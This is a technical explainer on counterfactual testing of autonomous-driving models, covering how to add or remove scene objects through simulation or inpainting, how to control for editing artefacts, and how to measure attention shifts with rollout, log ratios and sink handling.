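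Halpern later changed the definition so that the other variables can be held fixed only at their actual values. The analyst can therefore no longer remove the sign to test the car's effect. Under this definition, the car and the sign together are the cause, and each is only part of it. Halpern doesn't think anyone can show convincingly that one definition is right, and *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) counts dozens of papers that try to improve on Pearl's account. The dispute matters little for a driving test, because both definitions start from the same four speeds, but it is a good reason to publish those speeds and not just a verdict about "the" cause.

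A related case, preemption, is probably more common on the road. In the standard example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, and Billy's would have done so a moment later. A car queuing well short of the line is like Suzy's rock, because the ego vehicle has to stop for it before reaching the sign. But the four planned speeds could be the same as before.

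It helps to move the cues and see where the vehicle stops. If the car moves back two metres, the planned stop should move back about two metres too. If the sign and its line move by the same distance, the stop behind the car should stay where it is. The philosopher David Lewis proposed that one event causes another if altering the first changes whether, when or how the second happens. A well-known problem with this definition is that it counts too many things as causes. A poison may work more slowly on a full stomach, but hardly anyone would say that dinner caused the victim's death. Similarly, a parked van that slightly shifts the stopping point is not the reason the vehicle stops. The prediction should therefore specify whether changing the cue will affect the decision to stop or the stopping point.

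### Adding objects to an empty road

Lusvarghi, Gozalvez and Urbano Hidalgo (2026), in *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis*, argue for starting from an empty scene because removing objects one at a time can miss redundant ones. Suppose the ego vehicle is waiting to turn left at a T-junction and must give way to two approaching cars. If either car is removed, the other still blocks the turn, so removing them one at a time finds neither relevant. This is a thought experiment without measurements, but the logic is sound. They describe the two cars as "confounding" each other, but "overdetermination" is a better name because each car hides the other's effect without creating a false association.

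Their solution is to plan a trajectory with no other road users, add one object, plan again, and measure the average displacement error between the two plans. They did this with Autoware, an open-source driving system, in 10,000 simulated scenes at one T-junction. In one case, the ego vehicle was going straight on at 50 km/h, and adding a car from the left that was about to turn across its path changed the five-second plan by an average of 6.1 metres. When the added car instead stopped to let the ego vehicle pass, the plan did not change at all. Human annotators in an earlier dataset had labelled such a waiting car as important, presumably because it looks like a possible danger. A prediction that the plan will change can therefore be wrong even when the cue is one a careful person would watch.

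Adding objects one at a time has the opposite weakness. Suppose a slow car is ahead and another car is alongside in the next lane. The ego vehicle would overtake if the car alongside weren't there, so that car keeps it in its lane. But on an otherwise empty road, the ego vehicle has no reason to change lanes, so adding the car alongside has no effect and the method would classify it as irrelevant. Removing it from the full scene would reveal its effect. Lusvarghi and colleagues recognise the general problem and leave for future work the question of how objects affect each other's relevance.

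When Lusvarghi and Gozalvez later compared attention with relevance in PlanT 2.0, they went back to removing one object at a time. Under that test, an attention map that highlighted both cars at the T-junction would count as two errors, even if the model was giving way to both, because removing either car alone would not change what the model did. Some of the errors they attribute to attention may be due to this redundancy, although it's hard to say how many.

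The two methods together can still miss a cue. If there are two cars in the next lane and either would prevent the overtaking, removing one leaves the other in the way, and adding one to an empty road has no effect. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes accounts by Beckers in which a cause is a necessary element of a set that suffices for the outcome. The slow car and one of the blocking cars form such a set because together they keep the ego vehicle in its lane, and neither would do so alone. Finding this by experiment requires changing at least two cars at once.

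### When to run every combination

With $n$ cues there are $2^n$ combinations. Lusvarghi and colleagues report that Autoware takes about 160 milliseconds to plan one trajectory. At that rate, running all 1,024 combinations of ten objects would take just under three minutes. Running every combination of thirty objects, which they give as the most a vehicle might detect with its own sensors, would take more than five years. Removing each of ten objects in turn from the full scene and adding each on its own to the empty scene takes only 22 runs, including the two reference scenes.

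For two cues, the full design needs only two more runs than a simple before-and-after comparison. These runs are easy to add if the model takes a list of objects as input, and they are worthwhile whenever another cue in the scene calls for the same behaviour. The analyst also needs the full design before claiming that a model does not use a cue whose removal had no effect, and whenever an edit replaces one cue with another. With camera images, each new scene takes work and may introduce visible flaws, so the analyst should start with the scene that has neither cue. If the model still stops there, something other than these two cues is enough to stop it, and the analyst should examine its past motion or the road layout before making more edits.

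If only one cue could plausibly explain the behaviour, such as a red light on an otherwise empty road, one change to that cue and one matched control edit are enough. Three-way designs require eight scenes each, so they are best kept for cases like the blocked overtaking, where there is a specific reason to expect a cue to matter only in combination with others.

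## Making the edited scene

Harder edits are more likely to change something else in the scene or to leave part of the cue behind. Deleting a car from a list of objects takes one line of code, while removing it from a camera recording can require repainting several images.

### Editing a list or a top-down drawing

With an object-list model such as PlanT 2.0, the analyst only has to delete the cue's row or change its numbers. Each edit requires one extra run of the model, so Lusvarghi and Gozalvez could remove every object in turn from more than 80,000 simulated scenes.

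Even this edit has a side effect, because PlanT 2.0 gives each object a code for its place in the list. If the third row is deleted, the fourth takes over its code. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez measured the effect of changing only the order of the objects. In 1% of cases the planned speed changed by more than 2 m/s, and in 1% the path moved by more than 1.5 metres on average. Putting the cue last in the list before running either version should avoid most of this, because deleting it then leaves the other objects' codes unchanged.

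To remove a car from the Waymo models' top-down input, the analyst has to blank its box in all five recent drawings of the other road users. Otherwise the input shows a car that vanished a moment ago.

### Re-rendering in a simulator

If the model takes camera images, the analyst needs new images of the edited scene. In a driving simulator such as CARLA, the analyst saves the position of everything in the scene, deletes the cue and renders each camera's view again. Deleting a car also removes its shadow and reflections, because the simulator computes them from the objects present. If the model also takes earlier frames, the analyst replays the last few seconds without the car and renders those too.

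During the replay, the other vehicles should follow their original paths, so that only the cue changes. Some tools deliberately let them react. *CounterScene* (Jing, Hao and colleagues, 2026) uses a learned traffic model to change one road user's behaviour, for instance so that a driver no longer waits, and lets everyone else respond. This works well for creating dangerous test situations, but not for isolating one cue.

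The main drawback of simulation is having to build the streets and vehicles first. Rendered images also look different from camera recordings, so a model trained on real roads may drive differently in simulation. Comparing the two versions of the scene is still fair because both are rendered, but the result may not hold for real images.

### Rebuilding a recorded street

A newer approach turns a recording of a real drive into something like a simulator. The usual method, 3D Gaussian splatting, represents a street as a cloud of soft coloured blobs and adjusts them until the rendered views match the recorded images. In *Real2Sim* (2026), each object has its own cluster of blobs, so moving a car only requires changing its coordinates. The examples include moving a black car from the left lane to the centre, turning a white car by 15 degrees, and placing a copy of the white car two car lengths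 further on.

Every view comes from the same three-dimensional scene, so the edit is consistent across cameras and frames. *Physics-Aware 3D Gaussian Editing for Driving Scene Generation* (2026) reports that methods that readjust the blobs after each change take 2 to 10 minutes per edit for a whole scene, or 1 to 3 minutes for a chosen region, while methods that only move or delete clusters take seconds. The faster methods depend on each blob being assigned to the right object, which is harder when vehicles partly hide one another. Deleting a car can also leave its shadow behind as part of the road's colour, or expose ground that no camera recorded.

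In *DecoupleGS*, Li, Ni and colleagues (2026) designed a reconstruction of this kind for tests in which the model's driving determines what its cameras show next. They argue that earlier tools, from game engines to static reconstructions, all sacrifice some realism, speed or interactivity.

Video generators are less dependable so far. *TrafficImag* (2026) tests them on altered scenes from roadside cameras. On a shared set of 20 scenarios, the best generator, Seedance 2.0, made the requested change 55.0% of the time, compared with 43.3% for Sora 2 Pro and 35.0% for Veo 3.1. Editing still images worked better, with GPT Image 2 succeeding in 90.0% of vehicle removals and 76.7% of insertions. Insertion is harder because the new vehicle needs the right lane, heading, size, lighting and contact with the road, while a removal mostly needs a plausible background.

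### Removing an object from camera images

To edit a recording directly, an analyst usually uses a detector to find the object, a segmentation model to mark its pixels (the mask), and a generative model to fill the masked area with plausible background (inpainting). Inpainting is harder than covering the object with a black box, but the driving model might react to the box, since it wouldn't occur on a real road.

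In *What Do They See?*, Panda and colleagues applied these steps to nuScenes, a public collection of drives in Boston and Singapore. They took one front-camera image from each of 210 scenes, choosing the moment with the most objects in view. The detector YOLOv8 drew a box around each object, the segmentation model SAM2 turned the box into a mask, and Google's Gemini image editor filled in the masked area. Removing each object separately gave 3,062 pairs of original and edited images, about 15 per scene. The process takes little manual work, but the pipeline they describe has no step for checking the finished edits.

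They gave the VLA model Alpamayo 1 a single still image at a time and blanked all its other cameras, so a removed car can't reappear in another view or an earlier frame. However, the model then has to plan from much less information than it was designed to use.

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) kept the other cameras and the earlier frames, so they had to edit those too. They removed the object that each model's written reasoning gave as grounds for its manoeuvre. A detector located the object in the first frame where it was visible, and a video segmentation model carried the mask through the later frames. They repeated this for every camera that showed the object and corrected the masks by hand. For Alpamayo-1.5, 157 objects needed 1,332 masks, an average of more than eight per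 object.

They chose the removal tool by experiment. Five people each rated 100 edited examples on a five-point scale, with these mean scores:

| Question | DiffuEraser | RORem | ObjectClear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the edited image look real on its own? | 3.19 | 3.40 | 4.45 |
| Is the object gone and the background well filled? | 3.24 | 3.65 | 4.64 |
| Are its shadows, reflections and glare gone? | 3.21 | 3.44 | 4.67 |
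| Is the rest of the image intact? | 3.96 | 4.12 | 4.70 |
| **Overall** | 3.40 | 3.65 | 4.61 |

ObjectClear had its largest lead on shadows, reflections and glare, probably because it can edit beyond the mask. Manalu and colleagues used it for the final images and inspected the results. They discarded a scene if the object was still visible, the repair was obvious, or a trace of the object remained, such as the red glow of a removed car's tail lights.

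None of the rating questions covers whether the repaired patch looks the same from frame to frame. ObjectClear processes one image at a time, so the patch could flicker, which could affect a model that takes several frames even if each frame looks fine.

Some editors need only a written instruction and no mask, which makes it much easier to add a cue or change its state. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) had a vision-language model propose one suitable change per scene from a fixed list, such as turning a green light red or adding a pedestrian. They obtained 615 edited images from 1,000 Waymo scenes. But an editor without a mask can change any part of the image. In one failed edit from that study, the editor put a stop sign in an odd place, warped the scene and deleted the parked cars. Among mask-based tools, simple inpainting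 models often fill the hole with a random object (*CrimEdit*, 2025), so a removed car may be replaced by something else the driving model has to react to.

### Traces that keep the cue present

Removing a car from an image can leave behind its effects on the surroundings. *ROSE* (2025) lists shadows, reflections, emitted light, translucency and mirror images. *BeyondMasks* (Ekin, Sanli and colleagues, 2026) adds steam and physical traces such as dust trails. The usual visual similarity scores do not reliably reveal these remnants. Ekin and colleagues show edited videos with nearly identical scores, although the object's shadow or reflection remains in only some of them.

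*EffectLearner* (2026) gives a useful procedure for checking by eye. The checker works out the direction of the light from the shadows of nearby objects, then looks at the surfaces where the removed object's shadow would fall.

Other traces are easier to miss because the edited image looks perfect. The car may still appear in the frame from half a second earlier or at the edge of a side camera's view. If the model also uses lidar, which measures distances with a laser, the car's outline remains in that data. *Reference-Guided Diffusion Inpainting For Multimodal Counterfactual Generation* (2025) addresses the lidar problem for inserted objects by generating the camera image and the lidar data together from one three-dimensional box.

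Removing a stop sign usually leaves the stop line, and sometimes the word STOP painted on the road. The analyst should keep these markings when testing whether the model responds to the sign itself, but remove them too when testing whether it would drive on with no indication that it should stop.

Other drivers' behaviour can also reveal a missing cue. If a red light is edited out but the cars in the next lane are waiting, the model still has good evidence that the light is red.

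The ego vehicle's recorded deceleration may matter most. Manalu and colleagues and Gagvani and colleagues both edited only the images and kept the recorded motion. This isolates the effect of the image, but the motion still reflects how the driver responded to the cue. To measure how much motion matters in their own model, Gagvani and colleagues combined each of 9,000 images with three route instructions and two invented motion histories, one of a stationary car and one of a car moving steadily at 5.96 m/s. The history alone accounted for 24.0% of the variation in the internal features they studied, and the image alone for 14.3%.

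Their method also suggests fixing this by giving both versions of the scene the same neutral history. This works best when the ego vehicle is still some way from the cue, because few recorded drives contain a car that has been cruising steadily and is now two metres from a stopped truck.

### Odd scenes and unfamiliar inputs

An edit can succeed technically and still produce a scene that makes no sense. Deleting the red light at the head of a queue leaves four cars waiting for no visible reason, and deleting the second car leaves the third stopped behind a gap. *VOID* (2026) describes a tool that removes an object and also rewrites its physical effects on other things, such as a collision. In a driving test, however, rewriting the other cars would change several cues at once, so the scene often has to stay somewhat odd.

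A careful driver who came upon four cars stopped at a junction with no light would slow down, assuming something was wrong. If the model also slows down in the edited scene, that doesn't show that the light had no effect on its behavior in the original. The prediction should allow for this.

Unfamiliar images cause a more general problem. Let $x$ be the original image, $x'$ the edited one, and $x^*$ the image the camera would have recorded if the cue had never been there. If $f$ gives the planned trajectory, then

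$$f(x') - f(x) = \big[f(x^*) - f(x)\big] + \big[f(x') - f(x^*)\big]$$

The first bracket is the effect of the cue, which the analyst wants to know, and the second is the effect of the editing. The analyst observes only their sum, and the same holds for the attention map. The network is trained to respond sensibly to images like those in its training data. If $x'$ contains a smear or an impossible shadow, the second bracket could be large, and its size can't be inferred from the first.

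An artefact left by the edit might make the model brake, so that an irrelevant object appears to matter. It might also draw attention to the spot where the car used to be, so that the attention map hardly changes and the analyst wrongly concludes that the model does not attend to the stop sign.

In a simulator the analyst can produce $x^*$ by rendering the scene without the car. The analyst can then test a removal tool directly by inpainting the car out of the original render and comparing the model's plan for that image with its plan for $x^*$. Any difference between the two plans is the second bracket. The result may not hold for real images, which are usually harder to repair, but a tool that fails this test is unlikely to do better on them.

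### Checking the edit

With a real recording, the analyst has to estimate the editing effect indirectly. The simplest control is to run the same tool on an empty patch of road, with a mask of the same size at about the same distance. The contents of the scene stay the same, so any shift in attention or driving comes from the editing.

*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) reports a similar control for models that answer questions about everyday photographs. The researchers passed 500 images through an editor with the instruction to preserve everything, and measured how far the probabilities of a model's answers moved on a scale from 0 to 1. The average shift was 0.035, compared with 0.096 when the editor removed an object. When the model reasoned in words before answering, the figures were 0.079 and 0.138. Removal clearly had an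 effect of its own, but when the model reasoned first, the control edit produced more than half as large a shift. The control may also underestimate how much the editing itself contributes to the shift after a removal, because reproducing an image is easier than inventing what was behind an object.

Removing a distractor of similar size, such as a parked car, is a better match for removing the target, because both edits leave a hole that the tool has to fill.

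To check whether the editor made unwanted changes outside the mask, the analyst copies the original pixels inside the mask back into the edited image and runs the model again. If the plan and the attention map return to what they were before the edit, changes outside the mask had little effect; otherwise, the editor altered something there that affects the model.

Running a detector on the edited image can confirm that the cue is gone. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025), a study of seals in aerial survey images, reran its seal detector on the edited images and had experts compare the images side by side. A driving test should use a different detector from the one that located the object, since two runs of the same program tend to miss the same things. The second detector will find a half-erased car, but probably not a leftover shadow.

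Software can also check that the edit is in the right place. *Counterfactual Tests* uses this score:

$$\text{Consensus} = \frac{|M_{\text{actual}} \cap M_{\text{desc}}|}{|M_{\text{actual}}|}$$

Here $M_{\text{actual}}$ is the set of pixels that changed, and $M_{\text{desc}}$ is the set that a separate detector and segmentation model assigned to the object. The researchers rejected an image if the score was below 0.5 or if more than 20% of the image had changed. But when the winter sun is low, this rule could reject a good edit, because a car's shadow can cover more of the image than the car.

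Comparing the image encoder's output before and after an edit is also a useful check that the edit reached the model. *What Do They See?* did this for Alpamayo after each removal, using one minus the cosine similarity. The values at the object's position were negative, with magnitudes around $10^{-7}$, which the paper interpreted as a sign that the repaired area was more self-consistent than the original. But cosine similarity can't exceed 1, so this measure can be negative only through rounding, and $10^{-7}$ is about the size of rounding errors in ordinary computer arithmetic. The encoder's output at those positions may hardly have changed when the object was removed. Perhaps the wrong positions were measured, but such a result needs an explanation before anyone interprets the trajectories.

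People are still the best judges of whether an image looks right. In *SparseWAM*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had two annotators inspect every edit in a set of 1,600 image pairs, which included removed lead vehicles and added pedestrians. An edit passed if the change was complete, the road and other road users were unchanged, and the image had no noticeable flaws. The annotators rejected only 1.82% of the first attempts. The automatic filters in *Counterfactual Tests* were far stricter, passing 35.5% of candidates from one dataset and 41.1% from another, though some of the rejected images had no removable object. Human inspection also has a limit, because a network may react to flaws that people don't notice.

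If a driving result holds when the experiment is repeated with a second editing tool, flaws particular to one editor are unlikely to explain it. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) repeated its whole experiment with an older type of inpainting model, which left more visible flaws but different ones, and its main findings held.

Rejecting bad edits can bias the sample, because some objects are harder to remove than others. A lorry that fills half the view is among the hardest, and it is often the object that matters most. The analyst should decide which edits to reject before running the model, and report what was rejected and why. Among their pipeline's failures, Gagvani and colleagues list a scene in which the editor added a clear stop sign and the planned path became only slightly shorter. The image was fine, and the weak response may well come from the model.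 Discarding such cases would leave only edits to which the model responds.

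## Measuring whether attention moved

Two heat maps side by side can show that attention changed, but an analyst can't average visual comparisons over a hundred scenes. That requires one number per object for each version of the scene. The analyst also needs to know how much of the difference between versions would have appeared regardless of what the model had learned.

### From weights to one number per object

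For a spatial map like the Waymo model's, the simplest number is the attention share, the sum of the weights inside the object's outline:

$$s_o = \sum_{i \in M_o} \alpha_i$$

Here $M_o$ is the set of grid cells that the object covers. Kim and Bansal enlarged their 50 by 50 map to 400 by 400 pixels for display. The sum should use the 2,500 original weights, because enlarging a map smooths it and spreads weight across object outlines. It should also use the same outline before and after the edit, so that if a car is deleted, the sum after the edit measures the weight on the patch of road where the car stood.

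Large objects get more weight just because they cover more places. At 1.6 metres per place, a stop sign may cover one place and a lorry more than ten. To correct for this, the analyst can divide an object's share of attention by the share it would get if attention were spread evenly. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used a measure of this kind on models that control robot arms. They moved an object and measured the attention from its name in the instruction to its new position in the image. In one model, π0.5, the figure was 6.4 times the image average. Even so, in a set of 200 trials with moved objects, the arm reached for the right object only 42 times.

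In a transformer, the analyst first has to choose which rows of the attention tables to read. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez add up the rows for the PlanT 2.0 outputs that control the vehicle, namely the two waypoint tokens that set the speed and the twenty path tokens. This sum makes sense as a general measure of relevance, but it is awkward for a test about stopping because the path rows outnumber the waypoint rows ten to one, so a clear shift in the waypoint rows could disappear in the total. For a stop sign, it is better to use only the two waypoint rows.

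The next choice is how to combine layers and heads. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez compare three scores. The last-layer score averages the heads of the final layer and ignores the rest. The summed score adds the weights over every layer and head, as Renz and colleagues did for the original PlanT. The third score, attention rollout, follows the weights back through the layers to the input. It comes from Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*. If $W^{(l)}$ is the table of weights in layer $l$, averaged over heads, and $I$ is the identity matrix, then

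$$A^{(l)} = \tfrac{1}{2}W^{(l)} + \tfrac{1}{2}I, \qquad R^{(1)} = A^{(1)}, \qquad R^{(l)} = A^{(l)}R^{(l-1)}$$

The identity matrix represents the residual (skip) connection, and the two factors of 1/2 keep each row's sum at 1. In the final $R$, the entry in the waypoint's row and the car's column estimates how much of the waypoint token came from the car.

### A rollout by hand

Take three tokens in the order car, stop sign, waypoint, and two layers with invented weights. The zeros keep the arithmetic short. In the first layer,

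$$W^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.2 & 0 \\ 0.8 & 0.2 & 0 \\ 0.2 & 0.2 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.1 & 0 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 & 0 \\ 0.1 & 0.1 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

In the second layer only the waypoint's row matters. Suppose it is $(0.2,\ 0.6,\ 0.2)$, which becomes $(0.1,\ 0.3,\ 0.6)$ after averaging with the identity. Multiplying this row by $A^{(1)}$ gives

$$0.1\,(0.9,\ 0.1,\ 0) + 0.3\,(0.4,\ 0.6,\ 0) + 0.6\,(0.1,\ 0.1,\ 0.8) = (0.27,\ 0.25,\ 0.48)$$

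The three scores for the waypoint token disagree:

| Score | Car | Stop sign |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Summed | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Rollout | 0.27 | 0.25 |

The last layer gives the sign three times the car's weight, but rollout gives the car slightly more weight than the sign. They differ because the sign's token already contains a lot of information from the car when the waypoint attends to that token, as the second row of $W^{(1)}$ shows.

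Rollout can be a large improvement over the final layer's attention weights. Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer model to predict whether a sentence needs a singular or plural verb, then blanked out one word at a time to see which words mattered. The final layer's weights had a rank correlation of 0.29 with these effects, compared with 0.71 for rollout. On a model that classifies film reviews, where they used a different measure of importance, both correlations were close to zero (0.09 and 0.13).

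Attention rollout can also become worse at distinguishing output tokens as a model gets deeper. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (Biccari, Huang and Zuazua, 2026) treats rollout as a product of tables whose rows each sum to 1. Repeated multiplication can make the rows more and more alike, and this happened as depth increased in the paper's models, which predict a person's age from blood chemistry and similar data. If it happens in an eight-layer driving model, every output token will have almost the same rollout scores, and the analyst can't separate attention that bears on speed from attention that bears on steering. Rollout also leaves out the value vectors, the normalisation and the feed-forward layers, so it tracks only part of how information moves through the network.

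The last-layer score is a poor default. *SAGE* (2026) shows maps from a vision-language model given three prompts about an image. The early and final layers highlighted nearly the same regions each time, while the regions highlighted by the middle layers changed with the prompt. If a driving model behaves similarly, its last layer might hardly react to an edit that changes attention in other layers. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez also found the last-layer score the least accurate of the three scores as a guide to driving effects.

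An object can get a high summed score from strong attention in just a few heads, while rollout gives higher scores to objects that receive attention through many layers. Neither measure is right for every model. Choosing one before seeing the results matters most, because with 64 heads there are many chances to find one whose attention moved in the expected direction. If nothing had changed, about three of the 64 would still pass a test at the usual 5% level.

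### Why some shift is guaranteed

Suppose the cars ahead hold 0.60 of the attention, the stop sign 0.10 and everything else 0.30. If the cars disappear and no other score changes, the softmax divides the remaining weights by 0.40:

| | Cars | Stop sign | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scene | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Cars deleted | – | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The sign's share of attention has risen to two and a half times its original value, but its ratio to everything else that remains in the scene was 1 to 3 both before and after the edit, so the model has not reweighted them.

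A better measure of reweighting is the change in the log ratio between parts of the scene that survive the edit. For two places in the same softmax,

$$\log\frac{\alpha_i}{\alpha_j} = e_i - e_j$$

The total in the denominator cancels, leaving only the difference between the two scores. In the example, the log ratio of the sign to the rest is $\log(1/3) = -1.10$ both times, so the shift is zero. If the sign had instead risen to 0.40, with the rest at 0.60, the ratio would have doubled and the shift would be $\log 2 = 0.69$.

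*On the Invariants of Softmax Attention* (2026) gives a measure that needs no second object for comparison. The log of the ratio of a weight to its row's geometric mean equals the weight's score minus the row's average score. This works well for a short list of objects. On a grid of 2,500 places, the geometric mean depends heavily on how close to zero the smallest weights are, so the ratio of two shares is steadier.

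A model with a log-ratio shift of zero may still drive well. If it always scores stop signs fairly high and cars ahead even higher, it will attend more to the sign when the cars are removed, even though the sign's score stays the same. More of the sign's information then reaches later layers, which may be all that good driving requires. A shift of zero only rules out the stronger claim that the model detected the cars' absence and raised the sign's score in response.

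The log ratio also becomes unstable when the weights are tiny. A sign whose attention weight rises from 0.0001 to 0.0004 while the rest hardly changes gets a larger shift than one whose weight doubles from 0.10 to 0.20, so the plain attention shares belong in the results too.

### Where the log ratio stops being exact

The cancellation is exact for a single softmax if its other scores stay fixed. They do in the first layer of an object-list model, where each query and key depends only on its own token, provided that the surviving objects keep their position codes. The shift in any single head of that layer must therefore be zero apart from rounding, so any other value indicates a mistake in the analysis code.

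On a fixed grid, deleting the cars turns their places into empty road, which keeps some weight. Suppose the sign then has a weight of 0.20, the vacated places 0.20 and everything else 0.60. The sign's ratio to everything else is still 1 to 3. If the analyst counts the vacated places as part of "everything else", the ratio falls to 1 to 4, and the sign appears to have lost attention relative to the rest. The comparison should exclude those places in both versions. Excluding them doesn't correct for the Waymo model's convolutions, which let a deleted car change the scores of places nearby.

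In deeper layers, the surviving tokens have already exchanged information with the cars, so deleting the cars changes those tokens' queries and keys. A non-zero log-ratio shift there means that the scores changed, but it isn't enough to establish why. The sign may score higher because it now governs the driving decision, or because its token no longer contains a mixture of car and sign. *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition* (2026) notes that interventions on a full language model can change later representations and rankings in this way. It also found that adding background text lowered the attention on the relevant words, the reverse of the effect of deleting tokens. Adding an irrelevant parked car to a scene will usually lower the sign's share of attention too, which doesn't mean that the car matters to the model.

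Averaging over heads can also change the ratio of attention between two parts of a scene when no individual head has changed it. Suppose one head gives the cars 0.8, the sign 0.1 and the rest 0.1, while another gives the cars nothing, the sign 0.1 and the rest 0.9. The averaged weights are 0.1 for the sign and 0.5 for the rest. After the cars are removed, the first head splits its weight evenly between the sign and the rest, and the second is unchanged. The averaged weights are now 0.3 and 0.7, so the ratio of sign to rest has more than doubled, although it rose in neither head. Computing the log-ratio shift in each head before averaging avoids this problem. Summed scores and rollout combine the heads' attention tables first, so a changed ratio in their results is weaker evidence that attention moved.

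### What a highlighted place contains

Even a well-measured shift in attention towards the stop sign's position may not be a shift towards the sign itself, because the features at that position on a convolutional grid like the Waymo model's may partly describe neighbouring objects. Measuring the attention shares again with slightly enlarged outlines shows whether a result depends on the exact boundary.

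In larger models the mixing can extend across the image. When *What Do They See?* removed objects from the camera view of Alpamayo 1, the changes inside its language model mostly stayed at the positions where the objects had been. Buses were the exception, because removing one changed the representation of the whole image much more than it changed the bus's own positions. If attention moves to a shopfront after such an edit, it may be because the shopfront's token now encodes different information.

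In some driving models, the planner has no direct access to image patches. *Driving on Registers* (Kirby, Boulch and colleagues, 2026) compresses each of four camera images into 16 register tokens, which are learned tokens that gather information from the patches. The planner attends only to these 64 tokens. *NTR* (2026) studies a planner of the same type. An attention map for such a model has to combine two steps, from planner to registers and from registers to patches, so it has the same limits as rollout. The front camera's registers do seem to specialise, with different ones attending to the lead vehicle, the traffic lights and the pavement, but most of the rear camera's registers collapsed into near copies of one another.

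A more serious problem is that some tokens, called attention sinks, attract a lot of attention in almost any scene, whatever they contain. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) points out that a softmax can't lower all its weights at once, so some tokens receive weight even when none is relevant. In image transformers, this weight often goes to a few patches with unusually large feature vectors, which *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) describes as appearing in uninformative areas. Researchers first added register tokens to image models to take over this role from the patches. Kirby and colleagues use registers differently, to hold the content the planner needs.

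Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, examined ten vision-language models on questions about a small object in an image. They counted a patch as a sink if it lay outside the object and received at least 100 times the attention it would get if attention were spread evenly. In seven of the models, sinks held between a quarter and four fifths of the attention on the image at the layer where their share was largest.

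They then edited the sinks' keys to stop them from attracting attention. In four of the seven models, accuracy changed by three percentage points at most, and most of the freed attention went to a sink among the text tokens. The maps looked very different, though. Before the edit, the brightest patch almost never fell on the object in question, and afterwards it did in 16% to 72% of images, depending on the model. As a control, they removed a random direction from the keys instead, and the sinks kept their attention.

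In the other three sink-heavy models, all from the Gemma-4 family, the sinks carried values of ordinary size and dominated the output of their layers. Deleting every sink from the map would remove something those models use.

Robot models, which are closer to driving, show both patterns. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes a few image cells, found while debugging a robot, that served as "parking spots" for attention. One had a position code of size 313, against an average of 22. In a later version with registers and built-in sinks, the attention map for a popcorn-making task followed the bag that the robot was reaching for. But *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that the first and last tokens in the sequence of planned actions, which earlier work had called sinks, did not behave like sinks. Their position codes explained the extra attention,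 and their values were of normal size. The token that marks the start of the input did behave like a sink.

The analyst can look for sinks by averaging attention over many unrelated scenes and listing the tokens that receive high attention in nearly all of them. The analyst can then leave those tokens out of the log ratio and report the plain shares both with and without them. *Which Question Is Your Attention Metric Answering?* (2026) warns that this choice often goes unrecorded and can decide the result, since a large shared sink can make two heads with opposite preferences look alike. Object-list models need similar care. PlanT 2.0, for example, has tokens for the road map, the speed limit and the route, and a shift of attention from the map to the sign is a different finding from a shift from a parked car to the sign.

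### From one scene to many

A test over many scenes requires setting a rule for choosing them before computing the attention maps. For example, the rule could select every approach to a stop sign in the test recordings with at least one car waiting in front. Each scene needs three versions: the original, a target edit that deletes the cars ahead, and a control edit that deletes a parked car.

Let $g$ be the stop sign and $R$ everything else that is present in all three versions, with sinks and vacated places left out. For version $v$ of scene $k$, define

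$$L_k(v) = \log\frac{s_g(v)}{s_R(v)}, \qquad D_k = L_k(\text{target}) - L_k(\text{control})$$

$D_k$ is the shift in attention after the target edit minus the shift after the control edit. Attention in the original scene cancels out of the subtraction, but it is still worth measuring, because a positive $D_k$ could arise from the target edit raising attention to the sign, as the analyst predicted, or from the control edit lowering it.

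The threshold for a meaningful shift should come from separate scenes. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez reordered PlanT 2.0's list of objects and set their threshold for driving at the 99th percentile of the resulting changes. The same procedure works for attention, where a shift counts only if it exceeds the 99th percentile of the changes in $L_k$ caused by shuffling the list. For a camera model, edits to empty patches of road or repeated runs with different random seeds can replace shuffling.

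The analyst also needs a cutoff to decide whether the map highlights the sign at all. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez rank the objects by score and find the first drop where the ratio between adjacent scores exceeds $\beta$. Every object above that drop counts as highlighted. With invented scores of 0.30, 0.28, 0.10 and 0.09, a $\beta$ of 1.1 highlights the first two objects, because the first large enough drop is from 0.28 to 0.10. A $\beta$ of 1.05 highlights only the first. If the sign is the second object, the choice of $\beta$ determines whether it counts as highlighted, which is a good reason to fix $\beta$ early.

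The statistics should count scenes, not video frames. If attention moves to the sign by more than the threshold in 45 of 60 scenes, the success rate is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 63% to 84%. Taking 20 frames from each scene and treating all 1,200 as independent would narrow the interval to about 73% to 77%, but the extra precision is false because successive frames of one approach to a junction are nearly identical. For the average of $D_k$, the analyst can bootstrap an interval by drawing 60 scenes at random with replacement, computing the average, repeating this several thousand times and taking the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages. When several scenes come from the same drive or junction, the analyst should resample whole drives or junctions.

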